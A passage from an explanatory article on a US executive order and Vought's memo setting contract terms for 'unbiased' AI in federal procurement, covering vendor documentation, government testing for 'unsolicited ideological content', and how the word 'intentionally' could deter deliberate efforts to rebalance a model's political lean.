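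The final clause is weaker. As Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’*, it drops the list of principles and asks contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and objectivity. The government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says could mean very different things to different people. On 20 October the Pentagon issued its own contract templates, with a reminder that compliance with the order is mandatory.

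The order addresses training data only indirectly. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to report biased outputs, and summary documents about the model, which often describe its training in general terms. Agencies that want more information may ask about pretraining and post-training steps that affect factual accuracy, and about the vendor's own tests for bias. Vought's memo does not require vendors to list their sources or exclude any, and agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data where they can.

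The order's use of the word "intentionally" could also discourage some of the corrections that would make a model more balanced. A developer whose model picks up a lean from an ordinary web crawl probably has not encoded it on purpose. But a developer who adds right-leaning or left-leaning text to correct that lean has made a deliberate political adjustment, and an official who disliked the result could call it a violation.
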